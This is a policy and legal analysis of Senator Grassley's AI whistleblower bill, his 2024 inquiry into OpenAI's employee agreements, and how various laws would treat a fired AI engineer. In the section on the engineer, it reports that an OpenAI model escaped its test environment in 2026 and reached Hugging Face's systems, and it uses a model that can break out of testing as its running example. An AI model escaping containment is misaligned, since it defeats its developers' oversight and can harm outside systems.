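# Senator Chuck Grassley on whistleblower protections for AI lab employees

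## Grassley's whistleblower record and the gap in the law for AI workers

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, is the lead sponsor of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill he introduced on 15 May 2025. It would bar artificial intelligence companies from firing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise retaliating against workers who report dangers or breaches of law. US law forbids retaliation only for certain reports, which lawyers call protected disclosures. A warning about an AI system that is dangerous but lawful often falls outside that category.

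Grassley has served in the Senate since January 1981, after sixteen years in the Iowa legislature and six in the US House of Representatives. He has chaired the Finance Committee, which writes tax law, and since January 2025 he has chaired the Judiciary Committee for the second time. He is also president pro tempore, the senator who presides when the vice president is away. Whistleblowers bring him information partly because a committee chairman can demand documents, call witnesses and write to agency heads who have reason to answer. They also know his reputation. Grassley's *The False Claims Act Works* (2026) traces it to his first Senate term, when a Pentagon management analyst named Ernie Fitzgerald helped him expose what defence contractors were charging the government, including $640 for a toilet seat and $7,600 for a coffee pot. Grassley writes that his door has been open to whistleblowers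 ever since.

### The laws he wrote or backed

The False Claims Act amendments of 1986 grew out of the same concern with military spending. The original Act, which Abraham Lincoln signed during the Civil War, let a private citizen sue a contractor who cheated the government and keep half of the recovery. Congress weakened the law during the Second World War, and few cases followed. According to a 1981 report that Grassley cites, the Justice Department had taken civil action in only 28 of 393 fraud cases referred by other agencies. Grassley sponsored the Senate bill that revived the Act, and Ronald Reagan signed it on 27 October 1986. A citizen who sues now receives between 15 and 30 per cent of the recovery, and an employee who loses a job over such a case can win reinstatement and double back pay. Grassley puts total recoveries since 1986 at more than $85 billion, but whistleblower cases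 account for only part of that, because the total includes cases that government lawyers began themselves.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, led the bill in the Senate, and Grassley co-wrote it. A 1978 statute already forbade agencies to punish staff for certain disclosures, but employees depended on a government lawyer to take up their cases and seldom won. The 1989 Act let them take their own cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal for federal employment disputes. It also changed what each side has to prove. The employee must show that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the punishment, though not necessarily the main one. The agency then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Congress has since written that test into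 many of the statutes that cover private companies.

One of those is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. Grassley and Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, wrote its main whistleblower section. It protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. The employee complains first to the Department of Labor, and may go to federal court if the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days. Before 2002, no general federal law protected an accountant who told a superior that the company's books were false.

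Grassley wrote the 2006 tax whistleblower law while he was chairman of the Senate Finance Committee. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long paid informants, but at its own discretion. The new law set up a Whistleblower Office and made awards of 15 to 30 per cent mandatory in large cases, generally those with more than $2 million in dispute. Anyone with good information about tax evasion could claim an award, including people outside the company. However, employers could still fire informants for reporting until Congress prohibited it in 2019.

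The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act, also sponsored by Grassley and Leahy, became law in December 2020. It protects whistleblowers' jobs but offers them no reward. Employees, contractors and agents may report price-fixing, bid-rigging and similar crimes to the federal government or to a supervisor, and anyone punished for doing so can seek reinstatement, back pay and damages. The bill was uncontroversial, and the Senate had passed versions of it in 2013, 2015 and 2017, but the House let each one lapse.

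### The contractor bill of 2026

Grassley's most recent whistleblower measure to come close to enactment is the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, which he wrote with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. It matters for AI because AI companies also sell to the government. Federal law already gives employees of government contractors some protection, but the bill's supporters argue that this protection has gaps. Eric Burlison, the Missouri Republican who managed the House version, told colleagues that the inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development had found contractors reluctant to come forward because they lacked protection (Congressional Record, 2026).

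The text that the Senate passed in May, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), widens the law. It covers contractors as well as their employees, and former employees who made their disclosure before they left. It protects a person who refuses an order to break a law or rule related to a contract. It bars federal officials from asking a contractor to retaliate on their behalf, and provides for discipline if they do. No employment agreement can waive these rights, including an agreement, signed before any dispute arises, to take all claims to private arbitration.

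Peters and Grassley introduced the bill as S. 874 on 5 March 2025, and the Senate passed it on 29 April 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025). On 21 May, the Senate passed a nearly identical replacement, S. 4631, apparently to correct a drafting error, since the new text replaces a different paragraph of the defence contracting statute. The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, on 20 July. Existing law exempts the intelligence agencies from the contractor protections. The Senate text deletes that exemption and names the agencies among the bodies it covers, while the House text keeps the exemption.

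On 30 November the House took up the Senate's bill but postponed the vote after a member objected that too few colleagues were present, Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports. The House passed the bill with an amendment on 2 December, which sends it back to the Senate, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote* (2026). Given the July texts, the amendment most likely concerns the treatment of intelligence agencies. As of 5 December 2026 the bill is not law. The Senate must accept the House's wording, or the two chambers must agree on another, before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise the sponsors would have to start again, and Grassley would probably no longer be a chairman, since the majority party holds the chairs and Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Democrats on 2 December that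 they would have the majority in less than a month.

### How US whistleblower law is built

Most private-sector workers in the United States are employed at will, which means their employer may dismiss them for any reason unless a statute, contract or court decision forbids it. Whistleblower protections are exceptions to that rule, and Congress has created them one at a time rather than in a single law.

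The exception is broad for federal employees. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 protected their disclosures of breaches of any law, rule or regulation, mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The 1989 Act kept the last item and strengthened its enforcement. An employee who reports such a danger needs only a reasonable belief that it exists, even if that belief turns out to be mistaken, and does not have to show that anybody broke a law. The FBI and the intelligence agencies have separate and generally narrower systems.

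Both adjectives narrow the category. The Senate committee that wrote the 1978 provision gave the example of an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained that the agency was doing too little for the environment. That employee would not be protected, but a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who warned that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would be. Thirty years later, a federal appeals court applied the distinction by considering how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. The case was brought by Teresa Chambers, who had lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after telling a newspaper that thin staffing was making parks and parkways less safe. Under the court's approach, a remote or speculative danger counts for less, but a danger need not involve mass casualties to qualify, and in 2011 the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered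 the government to give Chambers her job back.

Federal whistleblower protections for private-sector workers are divided by subject. Separate statutes protect people who report hazards at nuclear plants, defects in aircraft, unsafe trucks, contaminated food or fraud against shareholders, but no federal statute of this kind names AI. The Department of Labor enforces more than twenty of these statutes. Each has its own list of protected reports and its own deadline for filing a complaint, which can be as short as 30 days. Congress passed many of them after a disaster or scandal in the industry they cover. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites Enron and the 2008 financial crisis as examples in finance, where Congress acted only after insiders had kept quiet and the damage had been done.

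### An engineer with a lawful danger to report

Suppose an engineer at a private AI company is testing a model before release and finds that it can break out of the isolated computers used for testing. The engineer tells a manager, who decides to release it anyway. No law forbids the release. The engineer then writes to a congressional committee, and the company fires the engineer.

The case is plausible. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger protections, describe an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They conclude that it would have been unclear whether the law protected an employee who had seen the risk and reported it to a government body beforehand.

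None of the five enacted laws in Grassley's record clearly protects the engineer. The 1989 Act covers government employees. The False Claims Act applies only to reports of fraud against the government, Sarbanes-Oxley to reports of fraud or breaches of securities rules, and the tax and antitrust laws to reports of tax and antitrust offences. A federal safety inspector who made the same report about the same model could invoke the 1978 standard, but the engineer, who knows the model better, would have to find another statute that applies.

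The strongest candidate for existing protection is federal contractor law, which accounts of the gap tend to overlook. If a company holds a federal contract or grant, the law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, provided they report it to a recipient on a statutory list. The list includes Congress and inspectors general but not the press. It is unclear whether the danger has to arise from the government's contract. The statute expressly ties gross mismanagement, abuse of authority and legal violations to a contract or grant but does not do so for danger, which favours an engineer who reports a danger unrelated to the contract. An employer would argue that Congress was regulating procurement and cannot have meant to cover everything a contractor does. Burlison's summary on the House floor lends this argument some support, since he described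 the danger as one "related to a contract or grant". The Peters-Grassley bill would make the engineer's reading easier to defend by putting danger in its own clause, separate from those about contracts. It would still not protect workers at a company with no federal money.

Securities law could also protect the engineer if the company has told investors that its models are safe or its testing sound. The engineer could then report possible fraud to the SEC, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids retaliation for such a report even at a privately held company. But this protection depends on a misleading statement, so the engineer would have little to report if the company had said nothing to investors about the risk or had described it candidly. Workplace safety law protects complaints about hazards to employees, but concerns about an AI model rarely involve such hazards. An industry statute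 might apply if the model were running inside an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

State law depends on where the engineer works. New York protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public even when nobody has broken a law. Most states, Sayidali and colleagues note, protect only reports of legal violations. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, protects safety warnings only when the risk is catastrophic, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Courts in many states also let workers sue if their firing violates a clear public policy, but judges usually look for that policy in an existing law, and the engineer has no such law to cite.

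The engineer may have some legal protection, but that depends on who the company's customers are, what it has told its investors and which state the office is in, none of which affects how dangerous the model is. The engineer also needs to know before writing to the committee, while a court would decide only years afterwards. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar complaint in an open letter, saying that ordinary whistleblower protections dealt with illegal conduct and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Restrictive employment agreements, which Grassley took up with OpenAI that summer, added to the pressure to stay quiet. His bill would give private AI workers a version of the standard that federal employees have had since 1978, so they would not have to identify a broken law to be protected.

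## Grassley's 2024 inquiry into OpenAI's employee agreements, and his reasons

Grassley's inquiry grew out of a dispute over OpenAI's agreements with departing employees. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking them to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. The ban lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticised OpenAI, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

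Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo wrote at the time that it was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, although the confidentiality terms he accepted when he joined still bound him.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the equity provision. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained company documents that Altman and other executives had signed, according to Gizmodo. His signature makes his account harder to accept, though it does not prove that he read the clause. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed exit agreements. Bloomberg's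 *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also released most of them from their non-disparagement terms. The exceptions were those whom OpenAI had also promised not to disparage. OpenAI made these changes under pressure from the press and its own staff, before Grassley had written to it.

The change left confidentiality agreements in place. The thirteen current and former AI workers who criticised whistleblower law in their open letter of 4 June, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), complained about those agreements too. They asked AI companies to adopt four principles:

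1. A company should not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. It should give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. It should support open criticism, provided that staff protect trade secrets.
4. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

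The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous channel, staff should use it first. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current employees all withheld their names.

### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July, a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers, Stephen Kohn, wrote to SEC chairman Gary Gensler asking the agency to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements. The letter supported a formal complaint the whistleblowers had already filed. They also gave the letter to Grassley's office, which shared copies with other news organisations after the Washington Post broke the story on 13 July. One of these was the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

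The whistleblowers alleged four violations, listed in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) by their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. They said OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities and to give up government whistleblower awards. They also said the agreements banned disparagement without an exception for reports to the SEC and required employees to keep the agreements themselves secret.

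Under the alleged consent term, an employee who suspected OpenAI of misleading investors about its safety testing would have to ask the company for permission before taking confidential evidence to the SEC. The request would identify the employee to the company, although federal law allows whistleblowers to report to the SEC anonymously through a lawyer. The company could then refuse permission or prepare its defence.

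A waiver of awards leaves the employee free to report but removes much of the reason to take the risk. When a whistleblower's information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. That payment may be the only compensation for someone who can no longer work in the industry.

SEC Rule 21F-17 could make all of these terms illegal. Under the rule, set out in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, "No person may take any action to impede" someone from telling SEC staff directly about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to, breaks the rule. The rule exempts certain information that lawyers hold about their clients.

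The SEC has applied the rule to the wording of contracts, even without proof that a company silenced anyone. In 2015 it penalised the engineering contractor KBR for requiring employees to get permission before discussing internal investigations, although KBR had agreed to correct the wording. In 2016 it took action against BlueLinx and Health Net over agreements that made departing staff waive whistleblower awards. Legal Dive reports that the investment firm D.E. Shaw paid $10 million because its confidentiality terms had no exception for SEC whistleblowers. OpenAI's private ownership would probably not have protected it, since in 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over a waiver of awards.

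However, the rule covers only communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law, not warnings to Congress about dangers that break no law. Kohn's firm also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). That law protects people who give trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. The SEC rule may also be open to challenge. Companies have generally settled cases brought under it rather than fight them in court, and the lawyer Keith Paul Bishop questioned the SEC's power to bring such cases in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*

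The claim that OpenAI broke the rule remains unproven. Kohn's firm calls the agreements illegal, but it represents the people who complained, and the complaint and its exhibits are confidential. Kohn wrote of "prior NDAs", and Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* reported that it was unclear whether they were still in effect. If OpenAI had already replaced them, it could still have faced a penalty, as KBR did. The SEC told Reuters that it does not comment on whether a submission exists (*OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). No SEC finding or penalty appears to have become public by December 2026, but that does not clear OpenAI, because the SEC does not usually announce that it has dropped an investigation.

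### The letter to Altman

Grassley's staff spoke with OpenAI's staff on 19 July and again on 29 July, and asked for records. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures" to regulators. He cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May, which had prompted several current and former employees to speak out. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Grassley gave Altman until 15 August to answer three questions:

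1. Had OpenAI changed its employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements to remove the restrictive provisions? If so, Grassley wanted copies of the new versions.
2. How many requests had OpenAI received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities? For each one, he asked for the records, including which authority the employee wanted to approach and whether OpenAI had allowed it.
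3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and what were the basis and outcome of each?

The answer to the second question could have shown how the alleged consent term worked in practice. Records of refused requests would have been strong evidence against OpenAI, but their absence would have proved little, since employees who were afraid to ask would have left no record.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois responded that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any national, state or local government agency, according to a Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald. She also said OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees" in May and updated its documents. "All" was too broad, because OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, had told another group of senators the day before that the company would not enforce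 non-disparagement agreements except in specific cases where they were mutual, according to NDTV.

If OpenAI's policy did what Bourgeois described, employees no longer needed permission to go to a regulator. Grassley could not check this because, according to his spokesperson, Clare Slattery, OpenAI had not yet provided the documents his staff had requested. Bourgeois's statement also did not address the alleged waiver of awards.

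OpenAI appears never to have published a formal answer to Grassley's three questions. It may have replied privately, but Grassley has not released a reply. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office's May 2025 announcement of the bill, mentions the letter but no response, and still describes the illegal NDAs as "alleged."

Grassley had limited means of pressing OpenAI in 2024. He was the ranking member of the Budget Committee, its senior member from the minority party, and could not issue a subpoena on his own. He has had more power since becoming Judiciary chairman, but news coverage up to December 2026 shows no further letter from him to OpenAI or any other AI company about employee agreements.

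Other members of Congress asked similar questions. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and four other senators wrote to Altman on 22 July about safety and non-disparagement terms, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). Kwon's reply was to these five senators. The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, asked on 8 August how OpenAI protected whistleblowers and handled conflicts of interest.

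### Grassley's reasons

Grassley believes Congress cannot keep up with AI unless people inside the companies tell it what is happening. In July 2024 he said that assessing AI's threats was part of Congress's constitutional responsibility for national security, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024). He argued that OpenAI's NDAs had to change if the government was "to stay one step ahead" of the technology. A year later he called whistleblowers "one of the best ways to ensure Congress keeps pace".

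The events of 2024 give this argument some support. In his reply to Schatz's group, Kwon said that OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research. Seven weeks later, the former OpenAI employee William Saunders (2024) testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about the company's Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He said that the team no longer existed and that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could have spent the computing power on other safety work, but without an insider the senators would have had only the company's account.

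Still, insiders were more effective when they went to journalists than to Congress. Journalists published former employees' accounts and leaked documents, and OpenAI had given up its claim on vested equity before Grassley's staff first called. A law that protects only reports to government and supervisors would leave speaking to journalists as risky as before.

Grassley also argues that restrictive agreements deter people from coming to Congress. His office described a "chilling effect" on current and former employees, and he has said that AI whistleblowers came to him wanting to expose things that were not right. Deterrence is hard to measure because those deterred stay silent. OpenAI's assurance that it never cancelled anyone's equity does not rule it out, since a threat can deter people without being carried out. Kokotajlo's choice shows that ignoring the threat could be expensive, but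 also that the threat did not stop everyone.

Later events suggest that better contracts would not be enough. In October 2026, three recently fired OpenAI workers said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The fired researchers warned that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). If the workers are right, OpenAI could still intimidate its staff after dropping most of its non-disparagement terms. But if OpenAI is right, the dispute is about ordinary confidentiality, which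 Grassley says he wants to preserve.

Grassley explained that position in a mid-2025 interview with A Starting Point, a website that publishes interviews with politicians. In excerpts released by his office, he called agreements that keep people from telling Congress about wrongdoing "a violation of free speech". That overstates constitutional law, because the First Amendment restrains the government rather than private employers. His case is stronger as public policy, because a private contract should not stop anyone from reporting wrongdoing to the government. He said that his bill would not end companies' rights to confidentiality, and that it was compatible with free enterprise because government is "legitimately a referee". Confidentiality and whistleblowing are compatible if an NDA still protects trade secrets from competitors but cannot block a report to the authorities.

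Grassley argues that his bill would give whistleblowers in AI equal treatment, protecting them "as we would any place in government or in the private sector". The comparison is sound for federal employees and workers in industries such as nuclear power, but weaker for the private sector as a whole, where protection is uneven. Most of the whistleblowing he described in the interview involved broken laws or misused public money, but his bill also covers dangers that break no law.

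In his public statements about whistleblowers, Grassley has not said whether he thinks AI could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. He said in the interview that his bill would bring transparency to the industry "before it's too late", but did not explain what he meant by "too late". His letter to Altman put "catastrophic risks" in quotation marks and gave OpenAI's definition in a footnote: hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the death or severe harm of many people. The open letter warned of possible human extinction, but Grassley cited it for its demands about NDAs and did not repeat that warning.

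## How a worker would use the bill, and how other laws would treat the same case

A worker's case under Grassley's bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would depend mostly on the bill's definitions. Congress has not passed the bill, so workers cannot rely on it yet.

### Who could report, and what

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. A company can still hurt former workers by blacklisting them with other employers. The bill defines an employer as any person or business engaged in commerce that pays someone for work, so it applies well beyond AI labs. For example, a radiographer could use it to report a hospital's diagnostic system. An outside researcher who tests a model without pay has no employer under this definition and therefore has no claim.

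The bill protects reports of AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations. An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology, by theft or otherwise. The worker does not have to show that anyone has acquired the technology, but it must match or exceed the state of the art at the time. The bill would protect a report of poor security around an older model only if the poor security amounted to an AI violation.

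An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law or rule connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. This second definition would help a worker whose company has broken no law. It adds national security to the dangers that federal employees have been able to report since 1978.

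Grassley's bill may also fail to protect a worker who is fired immediately after warning of a danger. The law for federal employees protects a disclosure of the danger itself, but in Grassley's bill the violation is the company's failure to respond to the danger. Suppose an engineer warns a manager about a model in the morning and the manager fires the engineer that afternoon. The company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond, so the engineer had no violation to report. A court might well reject that argument because it would leave workers unprotected when they give the earliest warnings, but the bill's wording leaves room for it.

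### Reasonable belief, and whom to tell

A worker who turns out to be wrong keeps the bill's protection if they reasonably believed they were reporting a vulnerability or violation. Courts applying the same words in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act ask whether the worker honestly held the belief and whether a reasonable person with the same training and information could have held it. An AI engineer's expertise would make a technical warning more credible, but a court would expect the engineer to notice obvious mistakes. The best evidence would be test results showing how often the model escaped and what it could reach, along with a record of what the manager decided after seeing them. A fear that advanced AI will one day escape human control would probably be too general.

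The bill protects a worker who gives the information to:

- the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor, or anyone else at the company whom the worker reasonably believes can investigate the problem or act on it.

It also protects workers who testify or help in an official investigation. They do not have to raise the matter inside the company first.

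The list leaves out the press, the public, independent safety researchers, and colleagues who have no power to act. It may also leave out the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models. The center works through voluntary guidelines and agreements, so a company could argue that it is not a regulatory agency. A cautious worker who reports to the center would also send the report to Congress.

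The bill protects only a "lawful act". An engineer who describes a danger to a Senate committee has a strong claim to protection, but one who breaks into a restricted server to get documents as proof may not. The bill also does not expressly protect someone who refuses to work on a dangerous release, although Grassley's contractor bill protects people who refuse an order to break the law.

### From complaint to court

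A worker who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor. The bill borrows its procedure from 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), which, according to eCFR, comes from an aviation law of April 2000. That statute gives workers 90 days from the retaliation to file. Grassley's bill does not state the deadline, so a worker who read only the bill could miss it.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles these complaints for the department, then notifies the employer and anyone else the worker has named. OSHA's aviation rule (2003) gives it 60 days to hear the employer's side and investigate. The burdens of proof are the same as in the 1989 Whistleblower Protection Act, but here they also determine whether the department investigates. The statutory text quoted in the DOL Administrative Review Board's *Palmer v. Canadian National Railway* requires the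 department to dismiss a complaint unless the worker makes an initial showing that the report contributed to the punishment, and to stop investigating if the employer meets its own, heavier burden.

The worker does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court settled that point in 2024 in *Murray v. UBS Securities*, a Sarbanes-Oxley case that applied the same burdens of proof. Timing can be strong evidence. If an engineer wrote to Congress in April and was fired a week later, a company that had praised the engineer's work in March would need a convincing explanation.

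If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury, unless the worker had caused the delay in bad faith. Many workers would get that choice, because a contested case can go through an investigation, a hearing before an administrative judge and an internal appeal. A worker who received a final decision in time could appeal to a higher court but would not get a jury.

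The bill limits court actions to six years from the retaliation, or three years from when the worker knew or should have known the important facts, with an outer limit of ten years. It does not make clear whether the earlier or the later of the first two deadlines applies. The ten-year limit suggests the later one does, since it would be pointless if six years were always the maximum. But a worker usually knows about a firing at once, so it would be safest to sue within three years.

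The time limits for suing under Grassley's bill closely match those in the Dodd-Frank Act, but Dodd-Frank lets whistleblowers go straight to court. The bill requires a Labor Department complaint first, and a worker who missed the 90-day deadline for filing it would generally lose the claim, even with years left to sue.

### What a fired engineer could recover

In the earlier invented example, the company fired an engineer for warning Congress about a model that could get out of its test environment. If the engineer earned $300,000 a year and wins 18 months after the firing, the lost salary is $450,000. The bill doubles back pay, so the company owes $900,000 before interest and costs. It must also reinstate the engineer with the same seniority and pay compensatory damages, including lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees.

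The sum would be smaller if the engineer had found other work. Courts normally subtract earnings from a new job from back pay, and the bill doubles the amount "otherwise owed", which suggests that the subtraction comes first. If the engineer had earned $200,000 in a new job during those 18 months, the back pay would be $250,000, which the bill would double to $500,000.

The bill does not mention equity, which can be worth more than salary at an AI company. Suppose another $600,000 of the engineer's stock would have vested during the 18 months. If a court treated it as back pay, it would double to $1.2 million and bring the total to $2.1 million. If the court treated it as compensatory damages, the engineer would recover it only once, for a total of $1.5 million. Courts have compensated workers for lost stock options in some employment cases, so the engineer would have a good argument for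 recovering the value at least once. The argument for doubling it is weaker, and a private company's shares are hard to price. If the company had cancelled stock that the engineer already owned, the court could order the company to return it under its power to grant "any other appropriate remedy."

These sums could matter a lot to the engineer but very little to a leading AI company. The bill has no fines or punitive damages. The company might worry more about a public trial, where its test results could become evidence.

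### What would happen to an NDA

No contract or company policy, including an agreement that requires arbitration first, could waive or alter a worker's rights under the bill. An engineer could sign an NDA covering all test results and still report them to Congress. The company could not use the NDA to defeat a retaliation claim or keep it out of court. If the company sued the engineer over the report, the engineer could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation.

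The company could still enforce the rest of the NDA, for example against an engineer who gave the test results to a competitor or a newspaper, and a non-disparagement agreement could still bar public criticism. This fits Grassley's stated aim of preserving ordinary confidentiality.

Grassley's bill would not prohibit companies from writing misleading agreements. An employer could keep an NDA that appeared to ban all outside reports. The ban would be unenforceable, but an employee who did not know the law might obey it anyway. By contrast, SEC Rule 21F-17, which OpenAI's whistleblowers invoked in 2024, lets the SEC penalise a company for the wording alone.

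### The same engineer under other laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the *Great American AI Act* in June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They followed it in July with the narrower *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The European Union applies its 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act.

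| Law | Would it protect the engineer? | Does it cover the press? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassley's bill (not enacted) | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific and the company failed to respond appropriately | No | Job back, double back pay, damages and legal costs |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Only if the engineer works on safety risks and the danger is catastrophic, or the company broke SB 53 | No | Court orders and legal fees, with no doubling of pay |
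| Great American AI Act (draft) | Probably | No | Same as Grassley's bill |
| FRONTIER Act (not enacted) | No | No | None |
| EU directive (in force) | Yes, for an engineer working in the EU, if the release may breach the AI Act | In some circumstances | Set by each member state |

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who was testing the model for safety would probably qualify. A contractor would not, nor would an employee who found the problem while working on something else. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, as Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

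The danger must also be catastrophic. SB 53 specifically lists a model that evades its developer's control, but the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the escape could contribute to dozens of casualties or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A model that could escape and disrupt one company's website would not qualify. The engineer might do better by showing that the company had broken SB 53, for example by ignoring safety procedures it had published, because the law protects reports of violations even when the danger is not catastrophic. A report to Congress might not be protected, because SB 53 covers reports to California's attorney general and to "a federal authority" but does not make clear whether Congress is one.

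In other respects SB 53 is stronger than Grassley's bill. It forbids frontier developers to make contracts that prevent protected reports, while Grassley's bill only makes such restrictions unenforceable. SB 53 also requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights and give them an anonymous way to report internally. Grassley's bill has neither requirement, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June House draft doesn't either.

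The whistleblower section of the House draft closely follows Grassley's text, with the same courts, deadlines and remedies. It draws on H.R. 3460, Obernolte's House version of the bill, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists among the measures folded into the draft. But the draft defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law, dropping security vulnerabilities and failures to respond to a danger. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* likewise describes protection only for reporting "a violation of federal AI law."

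On that description the engineer would lose, but the draft also protects any disclosure covered by the whistleblower law for federal employees, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8) and (9). That law covers disclosures of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so the engineer could probably rely on it. The reference would also avoid the problem in Grassley's wording, since it protects a report of the danger itself. A company could argue that the federal law covers only government staff, but a court would have reason to reject that reading because it would give the reference almost no effect for private workers. Still, it would be odd for the engineer's main protection to depend on a cross-reference that the sponsors' own summary does not mention.

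The draft could also take away state protection. For three years it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and DLA Piper names California's frontier law among those at risk. California could argue that its whistleblower section regulates employment rather than model development. If that argument failed, a California engineer would have to rely on the federal section.

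The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. It grew out of the broader June framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The Act would create a confidential channel for the public to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The engineer could try to use it, but a model that might escape has not yet caused an incident, and the Act would not stop the company from firing the engineer for reporting it.

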